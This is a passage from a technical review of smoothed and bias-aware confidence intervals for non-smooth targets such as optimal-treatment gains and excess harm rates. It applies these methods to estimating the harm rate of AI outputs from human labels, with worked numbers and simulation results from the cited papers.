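An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side would ignore the drift. Park uses the bias-aware interval that Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, developed for estimates with a known limit on their bias. Suppose an estimate is normally distributed and its bias is at most t standard errors in either direction. The interval is

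estimate ± cv(t)·(standard error),

where cv(t) is the 95% quantile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and variance 1. The distribution of this absolute value is called the folded normal.

| Largest bias, in standard errors | 95% critical value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.960 |
| 0.5 | 2.181 |
| 1 | 2.646 |
| 1.5 | 3.145 |
| 2 | 3.645 |

When t is at least about 1.5, the critical value is t + 1.645. A strongly biased estimate almost always misses the truth on the same side, so only one tail of the normal distribution matters, and 1.645 is the one-sided 95% quantile. Adding the whole bias to 1.96 would also give a valid interval, but an unnecessarily wide one, because an estimate cannot be biased upward and downward at once. For a bias of one standard error, the critical value would be 2.96 instead of 2.646.

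Park's interval inserts the largest absolute drift:

θ̂ ± cv(0.746r/se)·se.

The interval's coverage is at least the nominal level in large samples, according to the paper's corollary. This is consistent with Hirano and Porter's theorem because the interval allows for bias instead of removing it. The guarantee is pointwise, meaning it holds for each fixed population as the sample grows. In their own setting, Armstrong and Kolesár call an interval honest only if its coverage holds uniformly over a class of functions, because a pointwise guarantee can hold even when coverage is arbitrarily poor at realistic sample sizes.

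The interval could be shorter. Armstrong and Kolesár note that when the largest upward and downward biases differ, the analyst should first shift the estimate by their midpoint. For the drift above, this would mean adding 0.187r to the estimate, which cuts the allowance from 0.746r to 0.560r. Choosing s again for the shifted estimate would cut it further, to 0.528r. The two smaller allowances follow from the published bounds, but the paper uses the symmetric allowance.

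### A radius in place of the unknown error

Both the best steepness and the interval depend on r, the distance between the estimated regressions and the true ones. Nobody knows the true regressions, so Park calls this an oracle interval. To make it usable, the analyst replaces r with an assumed upper limit, the radius

a·sd(Y)·n^(−d).

The standard deviation of the outcome, sd(Y), only sets the units, so the result is the same whether earnings are in dollars or cents. The exponent d is the assumed rate of the first stage, and the multiplier a sets its size. The analyst then uses the steepness 0.746/radius and the bias allowance 0.746·radius. If the true error is smaller than the radius, the curvature error is smaller too, so the allowance is still large enough.

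The radius may also be too small with some probability δ. To keep 95% coverage, the analyst takes the critical value at level 95% + δ. For δ = 2.5%, this is the 97.5% quantile of the folded normal, which equals 2.241 when there is no bias and increases with the bias.

The radius is less objective than its formula suggests. With a = 1 and d close to ½, it is almost exactly sd(Y)/√n, the standard error of the plain average of Y. That choice assumes that the learner estimates the expected outcome of each kind of case about as precisely as the overall mean can be estimated. Park treats a = 1 as a benchmark and reports results for several larger values of a.

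Whether r can be estimated from the data is the same question that Armstrong and Kolesár face about the smoothness of a regression curve. In their setting, earlier impossibility results show that no data-driven choice of the smoothness limit can keep coverage over the whole class of functions without further assumptions. They recommend choosing the limit in advance from knowledge of the problem and reporting results for a range of values. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) calls this limitation fundamental.

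Held-out labels show the difficulty. The mean squared error of γ̂ on fresh yes-or-no labels is

E[(Y − γ̂(X))²] = E[γ0(X)(1 − γ0(X))] + r².

The first term on the right comes from randomness in the labels. It is unknown and usually much larger than r². In the running example it is 0.15, while a first-stage error of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. A test score of 0.1525 could therefore come from this imperfect fit or from a perfect fit to slightly noisier labels.

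Labelling outputs twice would separate the two terms if X is the full text and the two raters judge independently. The average of (Y1 − γ̂)(Y2 − γ̂) then equals r², because the random parts of the two labels are unrelated. This method is derived here rather than taken from a published procedure, and it needs many labels. With 2,000 outputs labelled twice, the estimate of r² has a standard error of about 0.004. Even if the fit were perfect, the testers could typically conclude only that r is below about 0.09. Ruling out errors above 0.05 would take about 18,000 outputs with two labels each.

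### Cases exactly at the cutoff

People with a benefit of exactly zero do not affect θ0 or the smoothing bias, but they do affect the variance. Their residuals enter the score with weight q(0) = ½, and the square of this weight puts an extra term in the variance:

¼·E[1(τ(Z) = 0)·{σ1²(Z)/e(Z) + σ2²(Z)/(1 − e(Z))}],

where σ1² and σ2² are the variances of the outcome with and without treatment. Without ties the term vanishes, and the variance equals the one that *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* gives for its unsmoothed estimator.

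For excess harm with a label on every output, the analogous term is ¼·P(γ0(X) = c)·c(1 − c). In the earlier example, 10% of outputs have a harm probability of exactly 0.5, and 2,000 outputs have labels. The standard error is 0.51 percentage points if an unsmoothed gate includes the tied group and 0.37 points if it leaves the group out. Smoothing gives the group a weight of ½, which makes the standard error 0.41 points every time.

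This stability depends on a strong assumption. Park assumes that the estimated representers approach the true ones, and that the product of their error and the first-stage error is negligible next to 1/√n. The paper does not derive this assumption from simpler conditions, and the assumption is far from guaranteed at the best steepness, s*. The slope q can change by up to s/2 per unit of t, so at s* a first-stage error of r can shift the weights by a root-mean-square amount of up to 0.53. This bound does not shrink as the sample grows, because s* rises as fast as r falls.

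In the tied group, for example, the estimated harm probability has a standard deviation of 0.035. With a steepness of 21, an estimate one standard deviation above the cutoff gives a plug-in weight of 0.84 instead of 0.5. The Lasso may average out such errors across many small groups, but not within one large group. The method's performance can therefore still depend on how cases are spread around the cutoff, even though the error bounds have no margin condition, because the condition on the representers includes part of that requirement.

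### From treatment gains to excess harm

Excess harm, E[max(γ0(X) − c, 0)], has the same form as θ0, with γ0(X) − c in place of τ(Z). It involves only one regression, and the cutoff c is known. The results in the rest of this section are derived from Park's proofs and are not published theorems.

Suppose every output in the sample has a human label. The smoothed score for one output is

(γ̂ − c)·Λ(γ̂ − c) + q(γ̂ − c)·(Y − γ̂).

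The representer is now a known function of γ0, so the testers can substitute γ̂ for γ0 and skip the Lasso step. If only some outputs have labels, the second term also needs the weight R/e0(X).

For a harmful output with c = 0.5, the unsmoothed score jumps from 0 to 0.5 as the estimated probability crosses the cutoff. With a steepness of 20, the smoothed score is 0.10 at an estimate of 0.47 and 0.39 at an estimate of 0.53.

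The curvature bound is half as large as before, because there is no second regression whose error could add to the first:

|curvature error| ≤ (s/4)·r²,

where r is now the root-mean-square error of γ̂ alone. The bound also holds when the testers insert γ̂ into the weight. The average score is then the tangent line to the smoothed integrand at γ̂, evaluated at γ0. Its distance from the curve is again half the second derivative times the squared error. For this target the bias bound therefore does not need the condition on the representers, although unstable weights near ties can still upset the standard error when the testers combine folds.

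The smoothing bias is still between −0.278/s and 0. Balancing the two bounds gives

s = √(4·0.278)/r = 1.055/r,

with a worst total bias of

2·√(0.278/4)·r = 0.528r.

The unsmoothed score goes wrong on an output only if γ0 and γ̂ lie on opposite sides of the cutoff. The distance from γ0 to the cutoff is then no larger than the first-stage error, so the bias is at most r in size. It comes close to r if every output has a harm probability of c + r and every estimate is just below c. Smoothing at the best steepness lowers the bound from r to 0.528r, but both bounds are proportional to r, so the smoothed estimator still needs an accurate first stage.

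### The allowance in the running example

In the running example, excess harm is 0.0156, or 1.56 percentage points, and the standard error with 2,000 labels is about 0.004. The table gives the bias-aware 95% interval for three sizes of first-stage error, assuming the testers know r and the estimate equals the true value.

| First-stage error r | Steepness | Bias allowance | 95% interval for excess harm |
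|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 | 0.053 | 0 to 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.026 | 0 to 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 106 | 0.005 | 0.004 to 0.027 |

The first two intervals would extend below zero, so the table cuts them off there. An interval with no allowance for bias would run from 0.008 to 0.023.

At r = 0.05 the allowance is larger than the excess harm the testers want to measure, so the data cannot show that any exists. The upper end of the interval is still somewhat useful, because a harm rate of 25% is compatible with an excess harm of up to 0.125, and the interval rules out more than half of that range.

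At r = 0.01 the interval is informative, but 2,000 labels are very unlikely to deliver such a small error. Suppose the outputs fall into k equally common groups, the harm probability is constant within each group, and the testers estimate it by the share of harmful labels. The mean squared error is then the average label variance divided by the number of labels per group, so

r² = 0.15·k/n.

For n = 2,000, an error of 0.05 corresponds to 33 groups and an error of 0.01 to about 1.3 groups. Even the overall harm rate, a single number, has a standard error of 0.0097. In the radius formula, r = 0.01 is roughly the benchmark a = 1, and r = 0.05 requires a multiplier of almost 5.

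Collecting more labels of the same kind does not shrink the allowance relative to the standard error. With k fixed, r and the standard error both shrink like 1/√n, so the allowance stays at about 1.16·√k standard errors, or 6.7 for 33 groups. If a flexible learner's error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the allowance takes up an increasing share of the interval as the sample grows.

The balance improves if the first stage has far more labels than the evaluation. Suppose a moderation team has an archive of 200,000 labelled outputs with the same harm probabilities, and the testers label 2,000 new outputs from the model under test. For 33 groups, r falls to 0.005 and the allowance to 0.0026, about two-thirds of a standard error. The interval extends 0.009 on each side, compared with 0.008 for an interval that ignores bias. These figures assume that the archive's raters and outputs are comparable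 to the new ones, since any systematic difference counts toward r.

Armstrong and Kolesár point out that analysts who ignore bias implicitly assume a limit on it, and they recommend stating that limit. A bias of half a standard error reduces the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to 92.1%. By the same arithmetic, an ordinary interval here would guarantee even that coverage only if r were below 0.0037, which is less than half the standard error of the overall harm rate.

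These allowances are for the worst population that the bounds permit. At a steepness of 21, the smoothing bias could be as large as 1.3 percentage points, but for the Beta(1,3) distribution in the running example it is only 0.3 points, because few outputs lie within the sigmoid's bend. The testers can use a smaller allowance only if they assume a limit on how many outputs lie near the cutoff.

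## How the smoothed intervals perform, and what a margin condition adds

The guarantee for a bias-aware interval requires a radius at least as large as the true first-stage error r, which is unknown for real data. In a simulation, the analyst knows r and can check whether an interval covers the truth for the reason the theory gives.

### Park's simulation

Park generated 1,000 artificial data sets with 2,000 people each. The expected benefit of treatment was exactly zero for a quarter of the people, and the true gain from treating only those who benefit was 0.375. Park set the radius with multipliers of 1, 10 and 12. The multiplier also determines the sigmoid's steepness, so a larger radius comes with a gentler slope. The conventional interval does not account for bias.

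| Multiplier | Runs where the radius covered the true first-stage error | Coverage of the conventional interval | Coverage of the bias-aware interval | Mean length of the bias-aware interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84.2% | 97.1% | 0.159 |
| 10 | 54.5% | 17.3% | 100% | 0.619 |
| 12 | 97.4% | 4.9% | 100% | 0.720 |

The conventional interval covers the true value too rarely at every setting. If the estimate is normally distributed and its standard error is correct, these coverage rates correspond to biases of about 0.95, 2.9 and 3.6 standard errors. The bias grows with the multiplier because a gentler sigmoid cuts off more of the gain.

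With a multiplier of 1, the theorem's guarantee never applied to the bias-aware interval because the radius was too small in all 1,000 runs, even though the interval was short and covered the truth 97.1% of the time. The two longer intervals differ in length by 0.101 on average, and nearly all of that difference should come from the bias allowance, which implies that each unit of the multiplier adds about 0.034 to the radius. The true error was below ten times that amount in roughly half the runs, so it was typically around 0.3, almost as large as the target itself.

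With an error of that size and the steepness for a multiplier of 1, the curvature bound ½·s·r² is above 1. The bound therefore allows a bias several times larger than the target, but the actual bias was about 0.03. The interval covered the truth because the bias in this population was far below the worst case. In another population with the same first-stage error, the interval could fail badly.

Only a multiplier of 12 comes close to meeting the theory's requirements. Its radius was large enough in 97.4% of runs, about the 97.5% needed by an analyst who allows a 2.5% chance that the radius is too small. The resulting interval contained the target in every run, but its length was nearly twice the target's value. Even an estimate equal to the target, 0.375, would give an interval from about 0.015 to 0.735.

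### The job-training data

Park also applies the method to 9,223 people from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a randomised experiment in the United States. The treatment is assignment to a training programme, the outcome is earnings, and the target is the average gain from training only the people it helps.

The intervals exclude zero only with the smallest multiplier, so their evidence for a positive gain depends on the most optimistic assumption about the first stage. The true first-stage error is unknown and cannot be estimated from the simulation, because the two data sets differ. A simpler analysis, a lower confidence limit for the average effect in the randomised groups, could also provide evidence of a gain. That limit is also valid for this target because training only those who benefit gains at least as much as training everyone.

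Park compares the results with those of Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), who looked for the best rule within simple classes based on education and earlier earnings. They estimated gains of $1,340, $1,364 and $1,489 for three such classes, and all three intervals excluded zero. Every estimate in the October 2026 version of Park's paper is lower. The best unrestricted rule cannot do worse than the best simple rule, so the lower estimates are consistent with the downward bias that smoothing causes. Upward bias in Kitagawa and Tetenov's estimates may also explain part of the gap, because choosing the rule that looks best in a sample tends to overstate its gain.

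### A limit on near-ties

Park's bound on the smoothing bias, 0.278/s, allows every case to sit at the worst possible distance from the cutoff. A margin condition rules this out by limiting how many cases lie close to the cutoff. Whitehouse and colleagues state theirs in terms of a density. For excess harm, let t be the distance between an output's harm probability and the cutoff. For small positive t, the density of this distance must be at most

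H·t^(δ − 1),

where H and δ are positive constants. With δ = 1, the density is bounded. With δ below 1, it may grow without limit near the cutoff, and with δ above 1 it falls to zero there. The condition says nothing about t = 0, so any share of outputs may be exactly at the cutoff.

The condition makes the smoothing bias shrink faster. An output at distance t contributes t/(1 + exp(s·t)) to the bias. Multiplying this by the density and substituting u = s·t gives

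|smoothing bias| ≤ H·s^(−(1 + δ))·∫ u^δ/(1 + exp(u)) du,

apart from a remainder from more distant outputs that shrinks exponentially. For δ = 1, the integral is π²/12, or 0.82. If γ0(X) has density f around the cutoff, outputs on both sides contribute, and the bias is about f·π²/(6s²). Doubling the steepness then cuts the bias to a quarter, whereas it only halves Park's bound. In the running example f is 0.75, so the bias is about 1.23/s².

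A margin condition can also shorten a bias-aware interval. The following calculation combines the two papers' bounds and is not a published result. For excess harm, the total allowance becomes

f·π²/(6s²) + (s/4)·r².

The best steepness is now (4π²f/(3r²))^(1/3). For r = 0.05, the allowance falls from 2.6 to about 1.5 percentage points. For r = 0.01, it falls from 0.53 to 0.17 points, which is less than half a standard error with 2,000 labels.

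The smallest possible allowance is proportional to r^(4/3) instead of r, so it is negligible next to 1/√n whenever r shrinks faster than n^(−3/8). An analyst can then drop the allowance and use an ordinary interval, as Whitehouse and colleagues do.

### Softmax smoothing and the window for β

Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the average outcome when each person receives the best of N treatments. They replace the maximum of the expected outcomes u1, …, uN with the softmax

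(u1·exp(β·u1) + … + uN·exp(β·uN)) / (exp(β·u1) + … + exp(β·uN)).

This is a weighted average that gives larger values much more weight, and it approaches the maximum as β grows. For two options with values 0 and t, it equals t/(1 + exp(−β·t)), which is Park's smoothed integrand with β in place of s.

The method then adds the usual weighted residuals to make the score orthogonal. An ordinary 95% interval is valid if both remaining errors are negligible compared with 1/√n, which requires β to be neither too small nor too large.

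- The smoothing bias is of order β^(−(1 + δ)), so β must grow faster than n^(1/(2(1 + δ))).
- The curvature error is of order β·r², so r must shrink faster than n^(−1/4)·β^(−1/2).

When δ = 1, the first condition requires β to grow faster than n^(1/4), and the second then requires r to shrink faster than n^(−3/8). If r shrinks like n^(−0.4), β must grow faster than n^(0.25) but more slowly than n^(0.3). With 10,000 observations, these two powers are 10 and about 16. If r shrinks like n^(−0.45), the upper limit rises to n^(0.4), or about 40. These figures are only a rough guide to how narrow the range of allowed β is, because the theory does not specify the constants that multiply the powers.

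| Density near the cutoff | β must grow faster than | r must shrink faster than |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/2), which is generally impossible |
| May grow without limit, δ = 0.5 | n^(1/3) | n^(−5/12) |
| Bounded, δ = 1 | n^(1/4) | n^(−3/8) |
| Falls to zero, δ = 2 | n^(1/6) | n^(−1/3) |

The convergence rate required under a bounded density is stricter than the usual n^(−1/4), but some first stages can meet it. If the judge's score is the only feature and the harm probability is a twice-differentiable function of it, standard curve-fitting methods reach n^(−2/5). A harm probability that depends on many features is much harder to estimate at this rate.

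In the running example, suppose the testers have 2,000 labels and want the smoothing bias and the curvature error each to be at most a quarter of a standard error, so that coverage stays at about 92% or more. The smoothing bias meets this limit once the steepness reaches 36. At that steepness, the curvature bound (s/4)·r² meets it only if r is at most 0.010, which is about the standard error of the overall harm rate. With the archive of 200,000 labels and 33 groups, r is 0.005, and any steepness from 36 to about 155 keeps both errors within the limit.

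These limits assume that the first-stage errors are concentrated where the sigmoid bends most. If the errors are about equally large everywhere, the average curvature error is about ½·f·r², however steep the sigmoid is. The slope of the smoothed integrand always rises from 0 to 1, so a steeper sigmoid bends more sharply but over a proportionally narrower range. With r = 0.05 and a steepness of 36, the average curvature error is 0.09 percentage points, compared with a worst-case bound of 2.3 points. Gaps this large help explain why smoothed estimators can do much better in simulations than their bounds imply.

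### Ordinary intervals with ties

Softmax smoothing adds no bias at a tie, because a weighted average of equal values is that value. Keeping β inside its window also stabilizes the weights on the residuals of tied outputs. These weights can stay unstable at Park's best steepness. A first-stage error of size r moves such a weight by at most about β·r/2, and β·r shrinks to zero inside the window, so the weights approach ½.

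The estimate therefore behaves like the value of a policy that chooses at random between tied treatments, and it has a normal limiting distribution at the root-n rate. Without ties, its variance is the smallest that any regular estimator can achieve. Luedtke and van der Laan had already obtained root-n intervals that allow ties, but their method refits the nuisance functions more times as the sample grows, while softmax smoothing needs only one set of fits per fold.

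The guarantee holds for each fixed population, not uniformly over all of them, so a group close to the cutoff can still cause a noticeable bias. Suppose 10% of outputs have a harm probability of 0.51. These outputs don't violate the margin condition, which only needs to hold within some distance of the cutoff, and that distance can be less than 0.01. But the sigmoid separates 0.51 from 0.50 only when β is well above 100. Under the rule for β that Whitehouse and colleagues use in their experiments, β gets that large only with several hundred thousand labels. With 100,000 labels, this group alone would bias the estimate of excess harm downward by about 0.6 standard errors.

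### Why log-sum-exp smoothing is biased at ties

Several earlier papers smoothed the maximum with a different function, the log-sum-exp, which is also called softplus:

(1/h)·log(exp(h·u1) + … + exp(h·uN)).

The parameter h plays the role of the steepness. If two options both have value u, the formula gives

(1/h)·log(2·exp(h·u)) = u + log 2/h.

The result is too high by log 2/h, or about 0.69/h, at ties, where the softmax has no error. For excess harm, if 10% of outputs are exactly at the cutoff and h = 21, these ties add 0.33 percentage points, close to the standard error of 0.41 points.

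A larger h does not solve the problem. If a fixed share of outputs is tied, the bias is of order 1/h, so h must grow faster than √n to make it negligible. The curvature error would then be negligible only if the first-stage error were smaller than n^(−1/2), which is generally impossible. A margin condition cannot help, because it does not restrict ties.

Without ties, the biases of the log-sum-exp and the softmax are much closer in size. If the density is flat near the cutoff, both are about f·π²/(6h²) in size, but in opposite directions. The log-sum-exp always lies above the maximum, so it overstates excess harm, while the softmax understates it. Overstating it may be preferable for a cautious upper limit on harm, provided the interval allows for the bias.

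### Coverage of the softmax intervals

Whitehouse and colleagues test their intervals on simulated data with 5,000 people, of whom 20% have a treatment effect of exactly zero. Boosted trees estimate the outcomes, and logistic regression estimates the probability of treatment. The smoothing parameter is

β = 1.5·n^(1/(2(1 + δ)))·log log n,

where the slowly growing last factor keeps β just inside the window. For δ = 1, this gives β = 27. Since an analyst would not know δ, they also try values above and below the true one.

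| True δ | Coverage with δ too low by 0.1 | Coverage with the correct δ | Coverage with δ too high by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| 1.00 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| 1.25 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 91.6% |

Each figure comes from 250 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Most of the results are therefore consistent with 95% coverage, but the last two in the bottom row are slightly too low. The experiment is too small to distinguish a method with 95% coverage from one with 93%.

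Assuming a δ that is much too high can reduce coverage further, because it makes β too small. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that smoothing bias is the main threat to coverage, and they recommend undersmoothing, which here means choosing a larger β when in doubt. But at the correct δ of 1, the smoothing bias in their design works out to only 0.0009, less than a tenth of a standard error. Any real shortfall at that setting more likely comes from the first stage, and a larger β would not fix it.

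In a second design, the treatment effect is a linear function of known features, but the baseline outcome can follow any pattern. Estimates of the effect's coefficients can then converge at the root-n rate, so β only has to grow more slowly than √n but fast enough to remove the smoothing bias. In this design, which had no ties, coverage was 94.4% whether the assumed δ was correct or off by 0.1.

Analysts cannot use the formula for β unchanged for harm rates, because its constant, 1.5, suits outcomes on the scale of this simulation, where most nonzero treatment effects exceed 0.3. In the running example with 2,000 labels, the formula gives β = 20, and the smoothing bias is then about 0.8 standard errors. That bias alone would lower coverage to about 87%.

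### Comparing the two routes

Park's method has changed considerably since the first version. The March 2024 paper imposed a margin condition that limited the share of people with a benefit between 0 and u, including 0 itself. This share must shrink to zero as u does, so the condition rules out ties at 0. The steepness and the bias allowance depended on the density of the benefits near zero. Park estimated this density as if the benefits were normally distributed, and acknowledged that there was still no proof of coverage when the bias and variance are estimated.

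In that version's simulation, which had no ties, the bias-aware intervals covered the truth 97.3% of the time. For the job-training data, the estimated gain was $979, with an interval from −$143 to $2,101. The October 2026 version drops the margin condition and allows ties, but requires a radius for the first-stage error instead. The table compares the two versions with the softmax method when the density near the cutoff is bounded.

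| | Park's 2024 version | Park's October 2026 version | Softmax method, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin condition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ties allowed | No | Yes | Yes |
| First-stage error must shrink faster than | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−3/8) |
| Guaranteed rate for the estimate | n^(−1/3) | The first-stage rate | n^(−1/2) |
| Interval | Bias-aware | Bias-aware | Ordinary |
| Main quantity to choose | Density near the cutoff | Radius | β |

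Whitehouse and colleagues criticise Park's method for converging more slowly than the root-n rate and therefore giving longer intervals. They cite the 2024 version, in which the standard error shrank more slowly than 1/√n. In the October 2026 version, the standard error shrinks at the root-n rate, so the reason they gave no longer applies. But the bias allowance still shrinks only as fast as r, and Whitehouse and colleagues' intervals are still shorter in large samples when their conditions hold.

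The difference in length between the bias-aware and ordinary intervals depends on the first stage. In the running example, the two are almost equally long with the large archive of labels, so avoiding the margin condition adds little length. With a first-stage error of r = 0.05, the bias-aware interval is about four times as long as the ordinary one. At that error and 2,000 labels, however, the worst-case bounds do not justify the ordinary interval, and its short length would come from assuming that the errors near the cutoff are harmless.

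If β or the sample is too small for the softmax theory to apply, the softmax interval stays short and gives no sign of its bias. Park's interval includes an explicit allowance for bias, but that allowance is only as reliable as the radius. Both papers leave open how to choose their main tuning quantity from data, and both assume that the estimated weights on the residuals are accurate enough. An analyst with a strong first stage and good reason to expect few near-ties can justify the softmax interval. Otherwise the bias-aware interval is safer, if the analyst reports it for several radii, including ones large enough to be credible.

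### Uses in machine learning and AI evaluation

Park's data concern job training, and the softmax experiments by Whitehouse and colleagues use simulated treatments. Neither paper includes an AI evaluation, so their coverage results do not show how the intervals would behave with human harm labels and features learned from text.

The softmax paper does cover one target directly relevant to judges, the calibration error of a judge that returns probabilities. Such a judge is calibrated if, for example, raters would label 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 as harmful. The calibration error is the average absolute difference between the score and the actual share of harmful outputs at that score. An absolute value is the maximum of a number and its negative, so softmax smoothing applies, with the judge's score as the only feature. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that the interval is valid under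 a margin condition but do not test it. The theorem also requires a positive limiting variance, which excludes a judge that is perfectly calibrated at every score.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) extends the idea to feature importance. A SHAP value x measures how much one feature contributes to the expected outcome for one case, and analysts often average |x| over all cases. A feature may be irrelevant for part of the population, in which case x and −x tie at zero. The paper replaces |x| with |x|·tanh(β·|x|), which is the softmax of x and −x, under the same margin condition and lower limit on β as before. If a feature is irrelevant for everyone, the limiting variance is again zero. The paper suggests setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide.

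## Smoothing a pass rate instead of an excess

The smoothed estimators of Park and of Whitehouse and colleagues target an average excess over a cutoff. Safety reports more often give the share of outputs above the cutoff, such as a harm rate or a pass rate. The derivative of this rate depends only on the outputs exactly at the cutoff, so the rate has no Riesz representer. A smoothed rate has one, but the representer's weights grow as the smoothing narrows, and so does the standard error. The best achievable error then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

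### Smoothing the distribution of a treatment effect

Levy and van der Laan (2018), in *Kernel Smoothing of the Treatment Effect CDF*, study the share of people whose expected treatment effect is at most t. Let b(W) be the expected effect for people with characteristics W, and let F(t) be the share with b(W) ≤ t. They replace F(t) by a weighted average of F over nearby thresholds:

F_δ(t) = ∫ (1/δ)·k((x − t)/δ)·F(x) dx.

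The kernel k is a weighting curve with total weight 1, and the bandwidth δ sets how far from t the average extends. Each person's contribution to the share then falls gradually from 1 to 0 instead of jumping as b(W) passes t.

The main result is the influence function of the smoothed share, which gives one person's contribution to the estimation error. Let Q(A, W) be the expected outcome for people with treatment A and characteristics W, and let K(b) be the smoothed contribution of a person with effect b. The influence function is

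K(b(W)) − F_δ(t) − (1/δ)·k((b(W) − t)/δ)·w(A, W)·(Y − Q(A, W)),

where w is one over the probability of treatment for treated people and minus one over the probability of no treatment for the others. The last term is a weighted residual, as in the orthogonal scores for excess harm. Its sign is negative because a larger effect lowers the share of people at or below t.

Levy and van der Laan use targeted maximum likelihood estimation rather than adding this correction to a finished estimate. The method adjusts the fitted outcome model until the weighted residuals average zero, then plugs the adjusted model into the formula for the smoothed share. A cross-validated version serves the same purpose as cross-fitting.

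### Variance, bias and remainder

The bandwidth δ affects three errors, including the estimator's variance. Only people whose effects are near t, a share of order δ, have residual weights of order 1/δ. The average squared weight is therefore of order (1/δ²)·δ = 1/δ, and the variance is of order 1/(nδ).

The smoothing bias depends on the kernel's order J, the lowest power whose average under the kernel is not zero. An ordinary symmetric bell curve has J = 2. The bias is of order δ^J if F is smooth enough, but of order δ for any kernel if F only has a bounded slope. Higher-order kernels reduce the bias by giving some thresholds negative weight.

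The third error is the remainder that the correction leaves behind. Levy and van der Laan bound it by two terms. One is the product of the errors in the outcome model and the treatment probabilities, divided by δ, which vanishes in a randomised trial. The other is of order

(largest error in b)²/δ,

and it remains even if the treatment probabilities are known. The error here is the largest over all W, not the root-mean-square error, and few guarantees for machine learning cover it. The paper notes that the highly adaptive lasso, a flexible regression method, has a guaranteed root-mean-square rate slightly faster than n^(−1/4) but no matching guarantee for the largest error.

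Balancing variance against squared bias gives a bandwidth of order n^(−1/(2J + 1)). For J = 2 this is n^(−1/5), and the estimation error is of order n^(−2/5). Levy and van der Laan require the largest first-stage error to shrink faster than n^(−0.35), which makes the remainder negligible next to 1/√n. This is stricter than necessary. The remainder only has to be negligible next to the standard error, which shrinks like n^(−2/5), so a first-stage error that shrinks faster than n^(−0.3) is enough.

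### Coverage of the smoothed share and the true share

A confidence interval that is valid for F_δ(t) can still miss F(t). Levy and van der Laan measured coverage of both in a simulation with one characteristic, a correctly specified outcome model and a kernel of order 10. They compared the fixed bandwidth n^(−1/21) with one chosen from the data at eight thresholds. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage of nominal 95% intervals across the thresholds.

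| Bandwidth | Sample size | Coverage of the smoothed share | Coverage of the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,000 | 94.0–95.8% | 0.1–94.7% |
| Fixed | 50,000 | 93.7–95.0% | 0% at every threshold |
| Data-driven | 1,000 | 89.3–93.4% | 61.2–85.8% |
| Data-driven | 50,000 | 93.8–95.5% | 1.0–94.5% |

With the fixed bandwidth, the intervals are nearly perfect for the smoothed share but useless for the true share, because they narrow much faster than the bias shrinks. The effects lie between −1 and 1, and the bandwidth falls only from 0.72 to 0.60 as the sample grows fiftyfold. At bandwidths this wide, a bias of order δ^10 is not necessarily small.

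The data-driven method tries 20 bandwidths, up to the fixed one, and looks for a run of at least five over which the estimate steadily rises or falls. If the estimate falls as the bandwidth shrinks, the method chooses the interval in that run with the lowest upper limit; if it rises, the one with the highest lower limit. This helps at most of the thresholds, but at one of them coverage of the true share drops from 86% with 1,000 people to 1% with 50,000. Levy and van der Laan call the rule somewhat arbitrary and a first step.

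Their second simulation tests the first stage, using 1,100 data sets of 2,500 people and an outcome model with sines, cosines and squares. Coverage of the smoothed share was between 91.7% and 96.2% when the first stage used the highly adaptive lasso. Logistic regression with interactions could not fit these curves, and the debiasing step could not correct for its large errors near the threshold, so coverage ranged from 0% to 81%.

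### The plug-in estimator and its rate

A plug-in estimator can also have a normal limiting distribution if the first stage is a regression on a growing list of smooth curves. *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* proved root-n normality for the average gain; for the share of people who benefit, the same paper obtains the rate

n^(−p/(2p + 1)),

where p is the smoothness of the effect function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. (The paper calls this number s, which here stands for steepness.) Chen and Gao prove that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case.

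With p = 1, the rate is n^(−1/3), the cube-root rate. With p = 2, it is n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data. As p grows, the rate approaches the root-n rate, n^(−1/2).

The rate does not depend on the number of features. Suppose the first stage uses k curves for each of d features, or k^d in all. Averaging along the boundary, which has d − 1 dimensions, removes the noise in every direction except the one across it, so the variance is of order k/n, as in a regression on one feature. The bias is of order k^(−p). Balancing the squared bias against the variance gives k = n^(1/(2p + 1)) and the rate above.

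The theorem's conditions again restrict the number of features. The product of the largest error in the fitted function and the largest error in its gradient must be negligible next to the standard error. With the usual error rates for spline regression, a rough derivation turns this into p > d, where p is the number of derivatives the function has and d is the number of features. A function of two features therefore needs more than two derivatives. With a text embedding of several hundred features, the requirement can't realistically be met unless the testers first reduce the text to a few numbers, such as judge scores.

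To compute a standard error, the paper uses a sieve Riesz representer, a weight that represents the derivative for error patterns built from a finite list of curves. No weight can represent it for every possible error pattern. The representer's size grows as the list gets longer, which is why the standard error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The calculation also needs an integral along the estimated boundary, which the paper approximates by integrating over a thin band around the boundary and dividing by the band's width.

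### Coverage and the share of people to train

In the main simulation in *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment*, each person has two features, and the treatment helps exactly the people whose features lie inside a circle. Coverage was 94.2% with 1,500 people, 94.8% with 3,000 and 94.9% with 6,000. In two variants where the target population reached closer to the edge of the data, coverage with 1,500 people was 92.6% and 92.3%.

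This design is favourable to the method in two ways. The effect crosses zero steeply, so few people are close to the boundary. The researchers also chose the number of curves once, from a data set of 6,000, and kept it at every sample size, so the estimated standard error halved when the sample quadrupled, as it would for a root-n estimator. The simulation supports the standard-error formula, but it does not test the method when the number of curves has to grow with the data.

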